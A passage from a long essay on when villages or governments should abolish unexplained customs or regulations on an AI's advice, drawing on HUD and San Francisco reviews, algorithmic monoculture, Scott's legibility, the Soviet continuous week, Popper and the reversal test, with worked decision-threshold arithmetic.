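That is a good reason to let supervisors remove single items, as they did through the amendments, but not enough reason to reject the whole proposal, since the other changes could easily outweigh one or two mistakes. Melgar also planned to look into follow-up legislation for the remaining concerns. Mandelman wanted to go further, saying the code needed "much more pruning".

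### Who had to make the case

Sanders notes that state legislatures, especially Republican ones, have also launched efficiency programmes modelled on DOGE, though not all of these involve AI. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered an AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025 to look for rules that contradicted statutes or repeated one another. It makes sense to use AI for this, because it can show each problem by quoting two passages. Officials still have to find out what a rule does before they repeal it.

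HUD and San Francisco differed at almost every step.

| | Federal tool at HUD | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | A recommendation on each section | A list of required reports |
| Who had to make the case | Staff who wanted to keep a rule | Officials who wanted to drop a report |
| Whom officials asked about usefulness | HUD staff, after the AI had recommended deletion | The departments concerned, before anyone recommended deletion |
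| Who could catch a mistake | HUD's lawyers, then the public | Supervisors, the clerk and the public |

San Francisco's process looks clearly better than DOGE's for finding out what a rule does, but the comparison is slightly unfair because San Francisco was reviewing reports, which are fairly safe to abolish. If the city drops one by mistake, somebody lacks some information for a year or two, and the board can bring it back. DOGE planned to move quickly through riskier material, such as housing rules, which may protect people who would be hurt before anyone noticed the rules were gone.

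The federal government could review its whole code San Francisco's way by dividing the work among many offices, though DOGE's supporters could reply that nobody has time. The city needed about thirteen months to get from a proposal covering 174 reports to a vote. At that pace, one office would take more than 600 years to get through 100,000 regulations, but 200 offices working at the same time would finish in a little over three years. They could start with the rules that cost people the most.

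Neither government started by asking the people its rules were meant to help. HUD could have asked tenants and building inspectors about the sections its tool had marked, and San Francisco could have asked who had opened each report in the past five years. The village council can do this more easily, because everyone who might lose something when the ceremony ends lives within walking distance.

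## What changes when one system's advice reaches many places at once?

The village council may be one of many that ask the same AI about their customs. If one village follows bad advice to abolish a custom, its neighbours can see what happens and avoid the mistake, but if every village follows that advice, none will still have the custom for the others to copy.

### A hundred villages with one adviser

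Suppose a hundred villages keep a custom that protects the harvest, and each has a 20% chance of dropping it because of bad advice. On average, 20 villages will lose the custom, whether they ask many advisers or one. If they ask different advisers whose errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30. If they all ask one AI and get the same answer, there is an 80% chance that no village loses the custom and a 20% chance that they all do.

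But the villages are much more likely to notice the mistake in the first case. Suppose losing the custom costs a village 15 sacks in an average year, and local luck typically moves a village's harvest by 20 sacks up or down. When 20 villages have dropped the custom and 80 have kept it, the difference between the two groups' average harvests has a standard error of

20 × √(1/20 + 1/80) = 5 sacks.

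A gap of 15 sacks is three times that, so it would probably stand out after one harvest. A drought wouldn't distort the comparison much, because it would hit both groups.

If all hundred villages have dropped the custom, they can only compare their harvests with earlier years, when the weather was different. If weather also moves the valley's average by 20 sacks from year to year, the standard error of that comparison would be about 9 sacks, even with ten years of records from before the change and ten from after. People could easily blame a loss of 15 sacks on a run of bad weather.

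If the 20 villages notice and copy the custom back after three years, they lose 20 × 15 × 3 = 900 sacks in total. If all hundred villages drop it and need thirty years to recover, they lose 100 × 15 × 30 = 45,000. With a 20% chance of that happening, the expected loss is 9,000 sacks, ten times the loss with separate advisers. Under these invented numbers, the shared AI could be wrong no more than 2% of the time, instead of 20%, to keep the expected loss as low as the separate advisers do.

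Kleinberg and Raghavan studied this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still leave society worse off than if noisier evaluators had judged independently. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the idea to courts, which would risk failing together if they all adopted the same system, even the most accurate one available.

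*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of a model that many institutions share as perfectly correlated. That seems too strong for village councils, which would describe their customs differently and sometimes get different answers. But even a weak correlation matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two villages' errors, the standard deviation of the number of villages that lose the custom is

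4 × √(1 + 99ρ).

With ρ at 0.1, this is about 13 villages instead of 4. With ρ at 1, it is 40.

Asking different companies' models would help less than the councils might hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The models also tend to share a secular outlook, so several might miss the same thing about a ceremony.

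### Dropping several customs together

An AI can be right about each custom and still give disastrous advice. Suppose the village's ceremony makes everyone sow at once, which starves the rats between crops, and another custom lets herders graze the fields after harvest, which removes the spilled grain that rats eat. Either custom alone keeps the rats' share of the crop at 5%, so the AI could truthfully say of each one that the council could drop it without losing more grain. But if the council dropped both, the rats might take 40%.

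If the council reviewed each custom separately and assumed the others would stay, it would approve both changes. It can't test every combination either, since there are 1,023 ways to drop one or more of ten customs. But it can drop one custom, wait, and then ask again about the other nine.

Customs in different villages can also support one another. A village that stops storing spare seed can borrow some after a bad year, as long as its neighbours still store theirs. An AI's advice to stop storing spare seed may therefore be good for one village, but if the whole valley gets the same advice and follows it, nobody will have seed to lend.

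Waiting between changes matters because harm can take years to appear. Suppose dropping a custom causes damage only after ten years. If the council drops one custom a decade, people will have a good idea what went wrong, but if it drops four a year, it will have dropped forty by the time the first damage appears, and any of them could be the cause. AI makes that pace possible, and the federal repeal tool reviewed rules much faster than that.

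German forestry shows how long such a delay can be. The political scientist James C. Scott describes it in the opening essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online debate about his work. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began replacing mixed forests with straight rows of same-age spruce or pine and clearing away underbrush, dead wood and litter. The new forests produced steady, cheap timber for nearly a century.

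But the litter and the plants and animals living in it had been building the soil. Once the trees had used up the fertility the old forest left behind, growth fell steeply. Storms and diseases also did more damage because the trees were all alike. Foresters ended up buying fertiliser and trying to bring back the birds and insects. Someone assessing the scheme after fifty years would have recommended it to everybody.

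### Planners who removed what they could not read

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is the best-known account of planners who abolished local arrangements they couldn't make sense of. He calls a place legible if an outsider, such as a tax collector, can easily identify and count what is there. Local arrangements often aren't legible. In Durham, Connecticut, people call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. This works well locally because residents can tell from the name where the road goes. But an ambulance dispatcher has to tell it apart from several other Durham Roads, so she needs the state's name for it, Route 77.

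Harm starts when officials rearrange people's lives to fit the map. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) summarises Scott's account of Tanzania, where President Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Nyerere wanted to give them schools, hospitals and clean water, and thought this was impossible while they lived scattered across the countryside. But many farmers ended up on poor soil or too far from their fields to guard the crops, and crowding encouraged cholera and livestock diseases.

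Scott thinks such disasters need four things, which *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* lists as an administrative ordering of society, a "high-modernist" ideology, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. High modernism is roughly the belief that experts can redesign a whole society from scientific principles. The review objects that the authoritarian state does the damage, and that listing all four causes is like blaming a wildfire on dry brush, drought, wind and a committed arsonist.

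This objection is partly reassuring about AI. A model can make thousands of customs legible to a distant official in an afternoon and give confident reasons for abolishing them, but it can't force anyone to comply. A village council that asks for advice and can ignore it is much safer than Tanzania's farmers were. The danger is greater where a government that already forces such changes starts using AI to choose them.

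In a 1999 review in the London Review of Books, Paul Seabright makes the broader complaint that Scott is unclear about what counts as failure. A plan can disappoint its supporters and still be better than no plan. Seabright finds Scott "infuriatingly" coy about whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. He also points out that traditional practice in some poor countries lets people cut umbilical cords with dirty, rusty sickles, and that modern hygiene and public health account for almost all the dramatic fall in infant deaths. His criticism seems right, and it means Scott's cases, like the famous customs discussed earlier, can't show how often planners do harm.

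Arrangements that outsiders can't understand can also protect local bullies. In the Cato Unbound debate, DeLong describes a tenant farmer in the sixth-century Roman Empire who begged his landlord for mercy and called himself a slave, though he was not legally one. The emperor was too far away, and knew too little about the countryside, to help him. The village's elders may likewise prefer that outsiders not examine their ceremony too closely.

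In *Burkean Conservatism, Legibility and Populism*, O'Hara argues that reformers mistakenly compare an existing institution, whose faults are visible, to an imagined replacement whose problems have not yet appeared. An AI could easily repeat this mistake in every village. When it describes a village without its ceremony, it will probably mention the extra weeks of growing season, but it may not mention the quarrels over who sows first, because they haven't happened yet.

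### The Soviet week without a shared day off

The Soviet government made a comparable mistake about Sunday. Before 1929, Soviet workers worked six days and rested on Sunday, when the machines stood idle too. Yuri Larin, a Bolshevik economist, proposed running factories about 360 days a year instead of 300. Wood (2016), in *Labor Days*, reports that labour officials were doubtful because factories already struggled to get enough supplies and workers. But Larin apparently won Stalin over, and within weeks the newspapers were praising his idea.

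The Council of People's Commissars' *Continuous Work Week*, a decree of September 1929, introduced four days of work followed by one of rest. Workplaces divided workers into five groups with different days off, so four-fifths of them were present on any day. Each person worked about 360 × 4/5 = 288 days a year, slightly fewer than before, while the machines ran a fifth more days. Religious holidays became ordinary working days.

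In June 1929 the government gave its efficiency experts two weeks to produce a plan, and some factories switched before there was one. By October 1930, about 73% of industrial workers were officially on continuous schedules, though some factories only pretended to have changed.

People noticed almost at once that they had lost their shared days off. If days off were assigned at random, a husband and wife would have a one-in-five chance of getting the same one, and three friends would have a one-in-25 chance. In October 1929, the newspaper *Pravda* printed a complaint from workers: "It is no holiday if you have to have it alone." The journalist Natasha Frost writes that in March 1930 the government began recognising families' requests for the same day off, the first of many small fixes to the scheme.

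Sunday had also given factories time to maintain their machines. According to Time's *Staggerers Unstaggered* (1931), factories found that machines without a weekly rest and tune-up broke down and wore out alarmingly fast. Managers also found that their assistants neglected the work on the managers' days off. Stalin (1931), in *New Conditions — New Tasks in Economic Construction*, complained that nobody was responsible for anything, so workers handled machinery carelessly. He blamed factories for adopting the new week "too hastily" and said the railways had made it work. He had backed the scheme, so he had a motive to blame how others carried it out. But he may have been right about the railways, which presumably had more practice at running every day.

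Nobody can say how much the new week changed output. *Conditions in Russia*, a United Press Association news report from November 1929, gives an official claim that the change had already raised output by 15% to 33%. But the country was industrializing rapidly anyway, and running machines for a fifth more days could produce a quick gain before the breakdowns began.

In the summer of 1931, most factories switched to a six-day week in which everyone rested on the same day, so the shared day off was back after about two years. Sunday did not return until the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Hours Lengthened and Freedom to Change Work Lost* (1940) restored it. The same decree lengthened the working day and made leaving a job without permission a crime punishable by two to four months in prison, so Sunday's return was hardly a victory for tradition. Someone who had worked seven hours on five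 days out of six now worked eight hours on six days out of seven, about 18% more.

Historians disagree about how far the 1929 scheme was an attack on religion. Frost thinks it mainly was, because a government that only wanted busier factories could have staggered days off within a seven-day week. Wood puts more weight on the leaders' faith in industry. If Frost is right, the planners understood one function of Sunday and wanted to destroy it. They could have met Chesterton's demand to explain what Sunday was for and still have overlooked its role in friendships and machine repairs.

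The government could correct this mistake fairly quickly because the machines broke down within months and everyone remembered having a day off together. Many people in the countryside had ignored the new calendar and kept going to market and church on Sundays. A mistake like the foresters' took nearly a century to show, and by then everyone who remembered the old way would have died.

### Can a society patch its mistakes?

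The Soviet government tried to patch its new week before abandoning it. People in Washington now disagree about whether governments can rely on patching to deal with AI. In *Society is Not Software* (2026), Littlejohn describes an unnamed senior official in AI policy who thought governments should let the technology spread, watch for problems, and then pass laws against specific harms. The official called this "epistemic humility" and a kind of Burkean conservatism. Littlejohn calls it "Burkean accelerationism" and thinks it is a delusion.

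Their arguments about how to regulate AI also apply to which customs an AI should recommend dropping. The official has a good point that nobody knows in advance which harms will matter, so an early law may forbid the wrong thing. But a new law is also an innovation, and Burke's caution about innovation extends to reforms meant to protect people.

Littlejohn replies that the official is treating society like software, which is unusually easy to repair. A company can correct a program overnight, but a house with cracked foundations may need rebuilding. People also reorganise their lives around a new technology and lose the skills it replaces, while the companies that profit from it become powerful enough to block new laws. He gives the example of parents who oppose banning phones in schools because they now expect to reach their children all day.

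He concludes that the burden of proof should fall on innovators. He quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who told the reformers of his day that they had to show both that the existing order should go and that their own should replace it. An AI that says only that the ceremony is pointless has addressed at most the first requirement.

How much harm a mistake does depends on how quickly people can repair it. Suppose a reform has an 80% chance of gaining a village 5 sacks a year and a 20% chance of losing it 30 a year. Over ten years, the expected gain is 0.8 × 5 × 10 = 40 sacks. If the village would notice a bad result and undo the reform within a year, the expected loss is 0.2 × 30 × 1 = 6 sacks, and the official is right that the village should try it. If the village wouldn't notice for ten years, the expected loss is 60 sacks, and it should leave the custom alone.

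Littlejohn is therefore right about changes that are slow to show their effects or hard to undo. But his rule seems too strict for a change that one family can try for a season, and if applied to every custom, it would also have protected foot-binding. He doesn't want the government to license every new technology, because he trusts federal officials no more than he trusts AI researchers to preserve the wisdom of earlier generations.

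Other conservatives are divided too. Compact's *On AI, Bernie Is the Last Conservative* calls AI the "ultimate devil you don't know" and praises Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, for proposing a pause. *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (Pethokoukis, 2026) rejects the idea that conservatives should oppose advances in AI.

### Reasons to worry less

Councils and governments still make the decisions, and the valley can be fairly safe if a few of them reject the AI's advice. Suppose the shared AI wrongly tells all hundred villages to drop their custom, but five refuse. With the earlier numbers, comparing those five with the other 95 gives a standard error of about 9 sacks after one harvest and about 4.6 after four. The loss of 15 sacks would then be easy to see, and the five villages could teach the others how to practise the custom again.

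This works only if the five are otherwise much like the rest. If the villages that refuse also have the worst soil, their harvests may be poor even if they were right to keep the custom. It would be better for the villages to agree beforehand that a few, chosen at random, will wait.

AI may also make reforms less uniform. In a passage that DeLong quotes, Scott explains that planners impose one plan on everybody partly because each exception takes more staff time and money. An AI can consider the soils, crops and customs of a hundred villages separately for very little money. A ministry that once had to set one sowing date for a whole province could ask the AI for a separate date for each village.

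But a hundred different answers can still contain the same mistake. An AI that doesn't account for rats may fit each village's sowing date to its soil and rainfall and still leave every village with more rats. Councils can reduce this risk by telling the AI things that only local people know, such as what happened the last time somebody sowed early.

Harmful customs also persist on a large scale, and leaving them alone hurts people too. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) studied parts of Germany that French armies occupied after the Revolution, where the French removed legal barriers that protected local oligarchies and established equality before the law. These areas appear to have urbanised faster than others, especially after 1850. In the paper's 2009 version, they wrote that their evidence did not support the view that institutions that evolved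 are inherently better than designed ones.

This is awkward for Burke, since these reforms came from the revolution he attacked. But urbanisation is only one measure of how well people lived, and oligarchs' privileges are not much like a ceremony nobody can explain. The gains were clearest half a century after the French arrived, so someone judging the reforms in 1820 might have called them a failure.

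Some customs are easier to end when everyone gets the same advice at once. If Mackie is right that families could only give up foot-binding together, an adviser that reached all of them in the same month could have told each one how many others were ready to stop.

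## Which deserves more weight, the unexplained custom or the AI's verdict?

The council can't check the elders' reasons or the AI's, so it has to judge both by their results. Hayek and Henrich defend customs this way, treating long survival as evidence that a custom works, whatever its followers believe about it. Some philosophers defend opaque software on similar grounds. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets out their theory, computational reliabilism, which builds on Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this theory, people may accept a computer system's output on a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task, even if they can't see how it works.

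When judging the ceremony, it would therefore be unfair to trust either the elders or the AI on their track record while demanding an explanation from the other.

Being right most of the time may also be too low a standard. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. But suppose losing a useful custom does ten times as much harm as dropping a useless one does good. An AI whose "pointless" verdicts are right 78% of the time would meet the definition, but villages that followed it would be worse off on average.

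*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers the proposal that when a person and a machine disagree, people should defer to whichever is more reliable, and concludes that computational reliabilism can't yet settle such disagreements. The council has a more basic problem, because nobody has measured how often the elders or the AI are right about ceremonies. It can still compare the records that the elders and the AI do have.

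### Comparing the two records

The ceremony has the longer record. It may be five hundred years old, while the model the council asked has probably existed for less than a year. Developers also keep updating models, and users often can't tell how an update has changed a model's behaviour, a problem known as update opacity. So a model's good record may belong to an earlier version that the council can no longer use.

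A custom's age is a poor measure of how much it has been tested, especially if no family is free to break it. A model can make a thousand forecasts in an afternoon, and researchers can score each one.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) did this for 1,459 questions from 36 papers. She gave six models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked what effect each treatment would have. She scored each model only on results released after its training data ended, which left only 21 papers for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra. It had the lowest average error but was tested on the fewest papers.

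GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If harvests typically differ between farms by 20 sacks, that is about one sack. Guessing the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. This is the best evidence so far that an AI can predict what will happen when people change something, and estimate how uncertain its predictions are.

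The ceremony's record is more relevant because it comes from these fields, as long as the crops and climate haven't changed much. Vivalt's models were given detailed plans written by economists, and she notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. The models also did very badly on a few papers, which accounted for much of their average squared error. Such large errors matter to a village that mainly fears a rare disaster.

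Models can do much worse when they have to simulate individual people. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) describes models playing the participants in two trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies produced estimates of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. These models were much smaller and older than Vivalt's, and they simulated people one at a time instead of forecasting the overall effect, so the two results don't contradict each other. But an AI that is good at one way of predicting a reform's effects may be bad at another.

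The council should also ask who suffered from past mistakes. If the elders chose a bad date, their own families went hungry too, which gave them a reason to choose better next time. This argument is weaker if the elders' relatives always got the tractor first, and it doesn't apply to foot-binding, where girls bore the pain of their parents' decision. The AI's developer loses nothing if the harvest fails and will probably never hear about it.

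The last difference is whether anyone recorded the failures. The valley has no list of villages that kept a harmful ceremony and broke up, or that dropped a useful one and went hungry. People see only the customs that survived. Vivalt, by contrast, reports the models' bad forecasts along with the good ones. The AI's record is much better kept, but it mostly covers other subjects. Councils could improve it with little effort by reporting what happened after they followed an AI's advice about a custom.

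These differences don't favor either the custom or the AI's verdict in every case. On a well-studied food taboo, the AI's record is relevant and its failures are easy to find, so its verdict should often outweigh the custom. If nobody has studied a ceremony, neither the AI's record nor the custom's is much help, and the council needs a way to act without knowing which is right.

### When the council should follow the advice

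Let *C* be what the village saves by abolishing the ceremony, such as the value of the extra weeks of growing season. Let *L* be what it loses if the ceremony turns out to be functional, and let *p* be the chance that it is. On average, abolition is worth *C* − *pL*, so the council should abolish the ceremony only if

*p* < *C*/*L*.

Suppose *C* is 1 and *L* is 10. The council should then abolish the ceremony only if the chance that it is functional is below 10%. If the council initially puts that chance at 30%, abolition without advice is worth 1 − 3 = −2.

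Now the AI calls the ceremony pointless. Suppose it says this about 90% of idle customs, and let *m* be its miss rate, as before. The chance that the ceremony is functional becomes

0.3*m* / (0.3*m* + 0.7 × 0.9).

If the AI misses 60% of functional customs, the chance falls only to 22%. Abolition is then worth 1 − 2.22 = −1.22, so the ceremony should stay. If the AI misses 10%, the chance falls to about 5% and abolition is worth about +0.55, so the ceremony should go. Abolition becomes the better choice when the miss rate is below about 23%.

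Both AIs could give identical advice with a stated confidence of 95%. A council that trusted the weaker AI's figure would estimate only a 5% chance that the ceremony had a function, and would abolish it when it should have kept it. A model's stated confidence is useful only if tests on similar customs have shown how often its advice is right at that confidence level.

Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to order a test. In an example from the National Academies, the chance of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would not order the test, because the result barely matters. The Academies describe a threshold model in which a test is useful only if it can move the chance of disease across the treatment threshold.

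Asking the weaker AI fails this standard. The chance that the ceremony has a function is 22% if the AI calls it pointless and 63% if the AI finds a function. The council should keep the ceremony in both cases, so it had no need to ask.

The decision depends on the council's starting estimate and the size of the possible loss, as well as the AI's miss rate. If the ceremony shows few signs of being functional, the council might reasonably start with a 10% chance that it is, instead of 30%. The weaker AI's verdict would then lower that chance to about 7%, which is low enough to abolish the ceremony. If the worst possible loss were only three times the saving, the threshold would be 33%, and the council could abolish the ceremony at the original 30% estimate without seeking advice.

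*L* is usually harder to estimate than *C*. The families can count the weeks they lose, but nobody can easily estimate the loss of a benefit they have not identified. The council could at least consider how bad the worst plausible case would be. Losing a greeting that turned out to be useful would probably do little harm, but losing a sowing rule that kept the rats down could do a lot.

### Trying it in a few places first

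The council doesn't have to choose between keeping the ceremony and abolishing it for good. Suppose a hundred villages hold the same ceremony, and all of them get the weaker AI's advice. One village drops the ceremony, and the others follow only if nothing goes wrong. If the ceremony is idle, every village ends up saving 1. If it is functional, one village in a hundred loses 10 and saves 1, for a net loss of 9. The average value per village is

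0.78 × 1 − 0.22 × 9 × 0.01 ≈ +0.76.

| After the AI says "pointless" | AI misses 60% of functional customs | AI misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ceremony is functional | 22% | 5% |
| Value of keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Value of abolishing it everywhere at once | −1.22 | +0.55 |
| Value of trying one village in a hundred first | +0.76 | +0.95 |

The trial is better than immediate abolition even with the good AI. The trial would be worth about +0.67 if the villages had never asked an AI. So where a good trial is possible, an AI's verdict is mostly useful for choosing which custom to try dropping first.

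The philosopher Karl Popper recommended reforming institutions in small steps like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, watch the effects and keep adjusting, as engineers do with machines. Reformers who change many institutions at once can't tell which change caused which effect.

Popper distrusted unexplained customs. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) describes how he contrasted an open society, whose members argue about their laws, with a closed one governed by magical taboos. But according to *Scientific Rationality, Political Rationality and the Problem of Tradition*, he also thought people must understand a tradition before criticising it. That sounds like Chesterton's view, but Popper's own method offers a way around this requirement. A successful trial could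 show the villages that they can do without the ceremony, even if nobody ever finds out what it was for.

Part of what the villages gain by waiting is what economists call quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes this as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting has this value only if people can learn something in the meantime. If a council puts off its decision for ten years while every family goes on sowing after the ceremony, it may know no more than it did at the start.

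The figure of +0.76 rests on the generous assumptions that the villages are alike, that the trial always reveals a function if there is one, and that nothing is lost by waiting for the result. Waiting lowers the value only slightly, to about +0.68 if the savings would come in evenly over thirty years and the trial takes three. Missing a function is much more serious. If the trial detects only half of real functions, the plan is worth −0.23, and the villages would do better to keep the ceremony. The trial has to detect at least 62% of real functions to be worth doing.

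One village is probably too few to test a change. In Ghana, Batistoni and colleagues set aside a fifth of the villages as a pilot, with ten or eleven villages for each treatment. In the pilot, the larger of two cash payments seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 percentage points. In a much larger group of other villages, it seemed to raise vaccination by 11.2 points, though even that estimate was uncertain. Villages differed so much that the chance selection of villages for the pilot hid the payment's effect.

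Given the harvest figures used earlier, the other villages would also learn very little from one village's result after one harvest, but with five villages over three harvests, the loss of a useful custom would be easy to see. Using five villages instead of one lowers the value of the original plan only from +0.76 to +0.68, so the better trial is well worth running.

### When a trial gives the wrong answer

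A trial can't detect a harm that appears after it ends. A three-year trial of skipping the two-day wait for manioc would produce some blander bread and no obvious illness, and everyone might then stop waiting. An AI can help by estimating how soon each possible harm would appear. If a harm would take twenty years to appear, the villages should either measure an early sign of it, such as cyanide in the bread, or not treat the trial as evidence of safety.

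A small trial can miss effects that appear only when many people change at once, such as the loss of the spare seed that villages lend one another. It can also make a custom look necessary when it isn't. If Mackie is right about foot-binding, a trial with one family would have left a daughter unmarried, and observers might have concluded that the custom was necessary. In both cases, the trial has to include everyone who depends on one another, such as farmers with neighbouring fields or families who marry among themselves.

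Alexander (2024) raises a related objection to Popper in *The Open Society as an Enemy*. Some problems are so intertwined that solving one makes another worse, and reformers have to consider them together. For example, a village might lose 10 sacks to pests if it drops the ceremony, and 5 if it switches to a faster-ripening seed but sows it late. If it makes both changes, the crop might ripen before the pests multiply, and the village would gain 20 sacks. If the council tried each change separately, it would reject both.

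This is a good objection to changing one thing at a time, but not to starting in a few places. Five villages could try both changes at once while the other 95 waited. They would learn less about what each change did, but they would find out whether the combination worked.

The hardest cases are customs that people can't bring back. If other villages keep the ceremony, somebody can teach it again, but the village in our example may be the only one that holds it. The council could still try dropping the ceremony for three years out of thirty. If the village can fully restore the ceremony, it loses only about a tenth of the 9 if the ceremony turns out to be functional, and the trial is worth about +0.58. If the village can't restore it, the trial amounts to abolition and is worth −1.22. The council would need to be at least 68% sure that it could restore the ceremony for the trial to be worthwhile.

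It can improve those odds. The elders could go on choosing a date each year and teach someone younger how they do it, even while some families ignore the date. This would also let the council check whether the elders' dates were any good.

### Is this just a bias toward what already exists?

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable power than the other. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% chose what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper service. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.8% wanted the better service at a higher price. A village might likewise defend its ceremony only because it already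 has it.

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord propose testing for status quo bias by asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to decrease it. Someone who says both would be bad has to explain why the present amount is the best available. A small increase or decrease would improve most amounts of most things, so it would be a coincidence if neither improved the present amount.

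The council can apply this to the length of the wait. Suppose families now wait three weeks, and the elders object to shortening it to two. The council can ask them whether four would be better. If the elders say no, they should explain why three is best. They might have a good answer, for example that most weed seeds sprout within three weeks and farmers can then clear the seedlings before sowing.

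The test works less well for deciding whether to hold the ceremony at all. Bostrom and Ord designed it for things that vary by degrees, and a village either holds the ceremony or doesn't. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

A cruder version of the question is whether the village would adopt the ceremony today if it didn't already have it. The answer is almost certainly no, but it would be no for every custom that nobody can explain, including the useful ones. The Fijian women would have had no reason to invent a taboo on moray eel if they had never connected the eel with illness. So the answer only confirms what the council already knew, that nobody can give a reason for the ceremony.

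One of several replies that Bostrom and Ord accept to their test is that evolution may already have found the best value for a trait. For example, the size of the human heart relative to the body is probably about right, because people with badly sized hearts would have left fewer children. They accept this reply only if the trait plays the same role today as when it evolved, with the same trade-offs. Evolution must also have had enough time to find the best value, and what helped people reproduce must also be good for them now.

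The same conditions make sense for customs that spread through cultural selection. The Fijian taboos do well on them because the fish are still toxic and the women who follow the taboos benefit. Foot-binding clearly fails the last condition because it spread as families tried to secure money or marriages, and it crippled the girls. The council doesn't know enough about its ceremony to say that it meets any of the conditions, so the elders can't rely on this reply alone.

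The other reply is that the burden of changing may outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might not benefit from adopting the metric system even though that system is better. They warn that people easily exaggerate the one-time burden of switching relative to the lasting benefits.

The decision rule can include the cost of changing, *T*. The village should abolish an existing ceremony if *p* is below (*C* − *T*)/*L*, and revive a lapsed one if *p* is above (*C* + *T*)/*L*. With *T* at 0.3 and the earlier numbers, those limits are 7% and 13%. If *p* is between them, the village should leave things as they are, whether or not it still holds the ceremony. Outside that range, the current arrangement doesn't affect the decision. At 22%, for example, the village should keep its ceremony, or revive it if it lapsed last year.

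The rule does not imply that a village should invent a ceremony at random. A new ceremony has never gone through any selection, so the chance that it protects the harvest is close to zero. The rule treats the old ceremony differently because of the evidence, not because of a preference for old things.

Bostrom and Ord's second test may help the council more. Suppose longer winters shorten the growing season by three weeks, and the village drops the wait to make up for it. When the winters return to normal some years later, should the village bring the wait back? If everyone would rather keep the extra three weeks, that suggests they would be better off without the wait today. Bostrom and Ord argue that such an answer already takes into account the risks and burdens of changing. But the villagers can consider only the risks they know about. If they have never connected the wait with rats,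 their answer won't account for rats, so the council can use the tests to find a bias in what people want but not to find a hidden function.

### Customs that injure people

When a custom visibly hurts someone, the injury counts toward *C*, because abolition prevents it. If the injury is worth 15 and the function is worth 10 on the same scale, *C*/*L* is 1.5. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, people should then abolish the custom even if they are certain that it has a function.

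Waiting for a trial can also harm people. Suppose that a hundred villages each bind the feet of five girls a year. A three-year trial in one village would leave 1,485 girls with bound feet in the other 99. In this case, a careful reformer should first stop the custom everywhere, as fast as is safe, and then find out what else people have lost. If Bossen and Gates are right, poor families would have lost the income from their daughters' handwork, and reformers could have looked for a way to replace it.

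One flaw in the rule is that it adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a large enough benefit to parents could outweigh their daughters' pain. Popper rejected this kind of trade-off because he thought that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". He thought politics should aim to reduce suffering before it tries to increase happiness, and he expected people to agree more easily on what counts as misery than on what would make everyone happy.

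His principle gives a clear answer if parents bind their daughters' feet to gain status. It is less help when both sides suffer, for instance if a family can't feed its younger children without the income from handwork. Even then, the argument supports feeding the children some other way and doesn't show that a six-year-old's feet should be bound to provide for them.

Consent matters whatever function a custom serves. If an adult freely chooses a long fast or a painful initiation, the council has no right to forbid it just because an AI finds that it does nothing. A small child can't consent to a permanent injury, even if the custom is proven to help the household. Many cases fall in between. A woman may say that she accepts a custom when she would lose her home by refusing, so the council should find out what happens to people who refuse before it counts their agreement.

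The village's ceremony is one of these in-between cases. Families who wait only because they fear losing their neighbours' help haven't really agreed to wait. That is a good reason to let them opt out, even if the ceremony is useful, unless that would harm other people. If early sowing would send rats into the next field, the neighbours should have a say too.

### Who should decide, and what the AI should tell them

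The decision rule combines a question of fact with questions of value. Whether the ceremony protects the harvest is a question of fact, and the AI may know more about it than anyone in the village. The people who have to live with the result should decide how much the extra weeks are worth and whose losses count.

Suppose the village accepts that the chance of a function is 22% and that losing it would do 10 units of harm. The younger families value the extra weeks at 3 units, so their threshold is 30%, and they should want to end the ceremony. The elders value them at 0.5 units, so their threshold is 5%, and they should want to keep it. Neither group has made a mistake, and a better AI would not end the disagreement, because the two groups value the weeks differently.

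Cornelissen similarly argues that Popper's scientific approach to politics can justify a choice of means but can't account for a choice of ends. He quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who wrote that when people agree on ends, the remaining questions are about means and are "capable of being settled by experts or machines". The village does not agree on ends, so it should not leave the decision to experts or machines.

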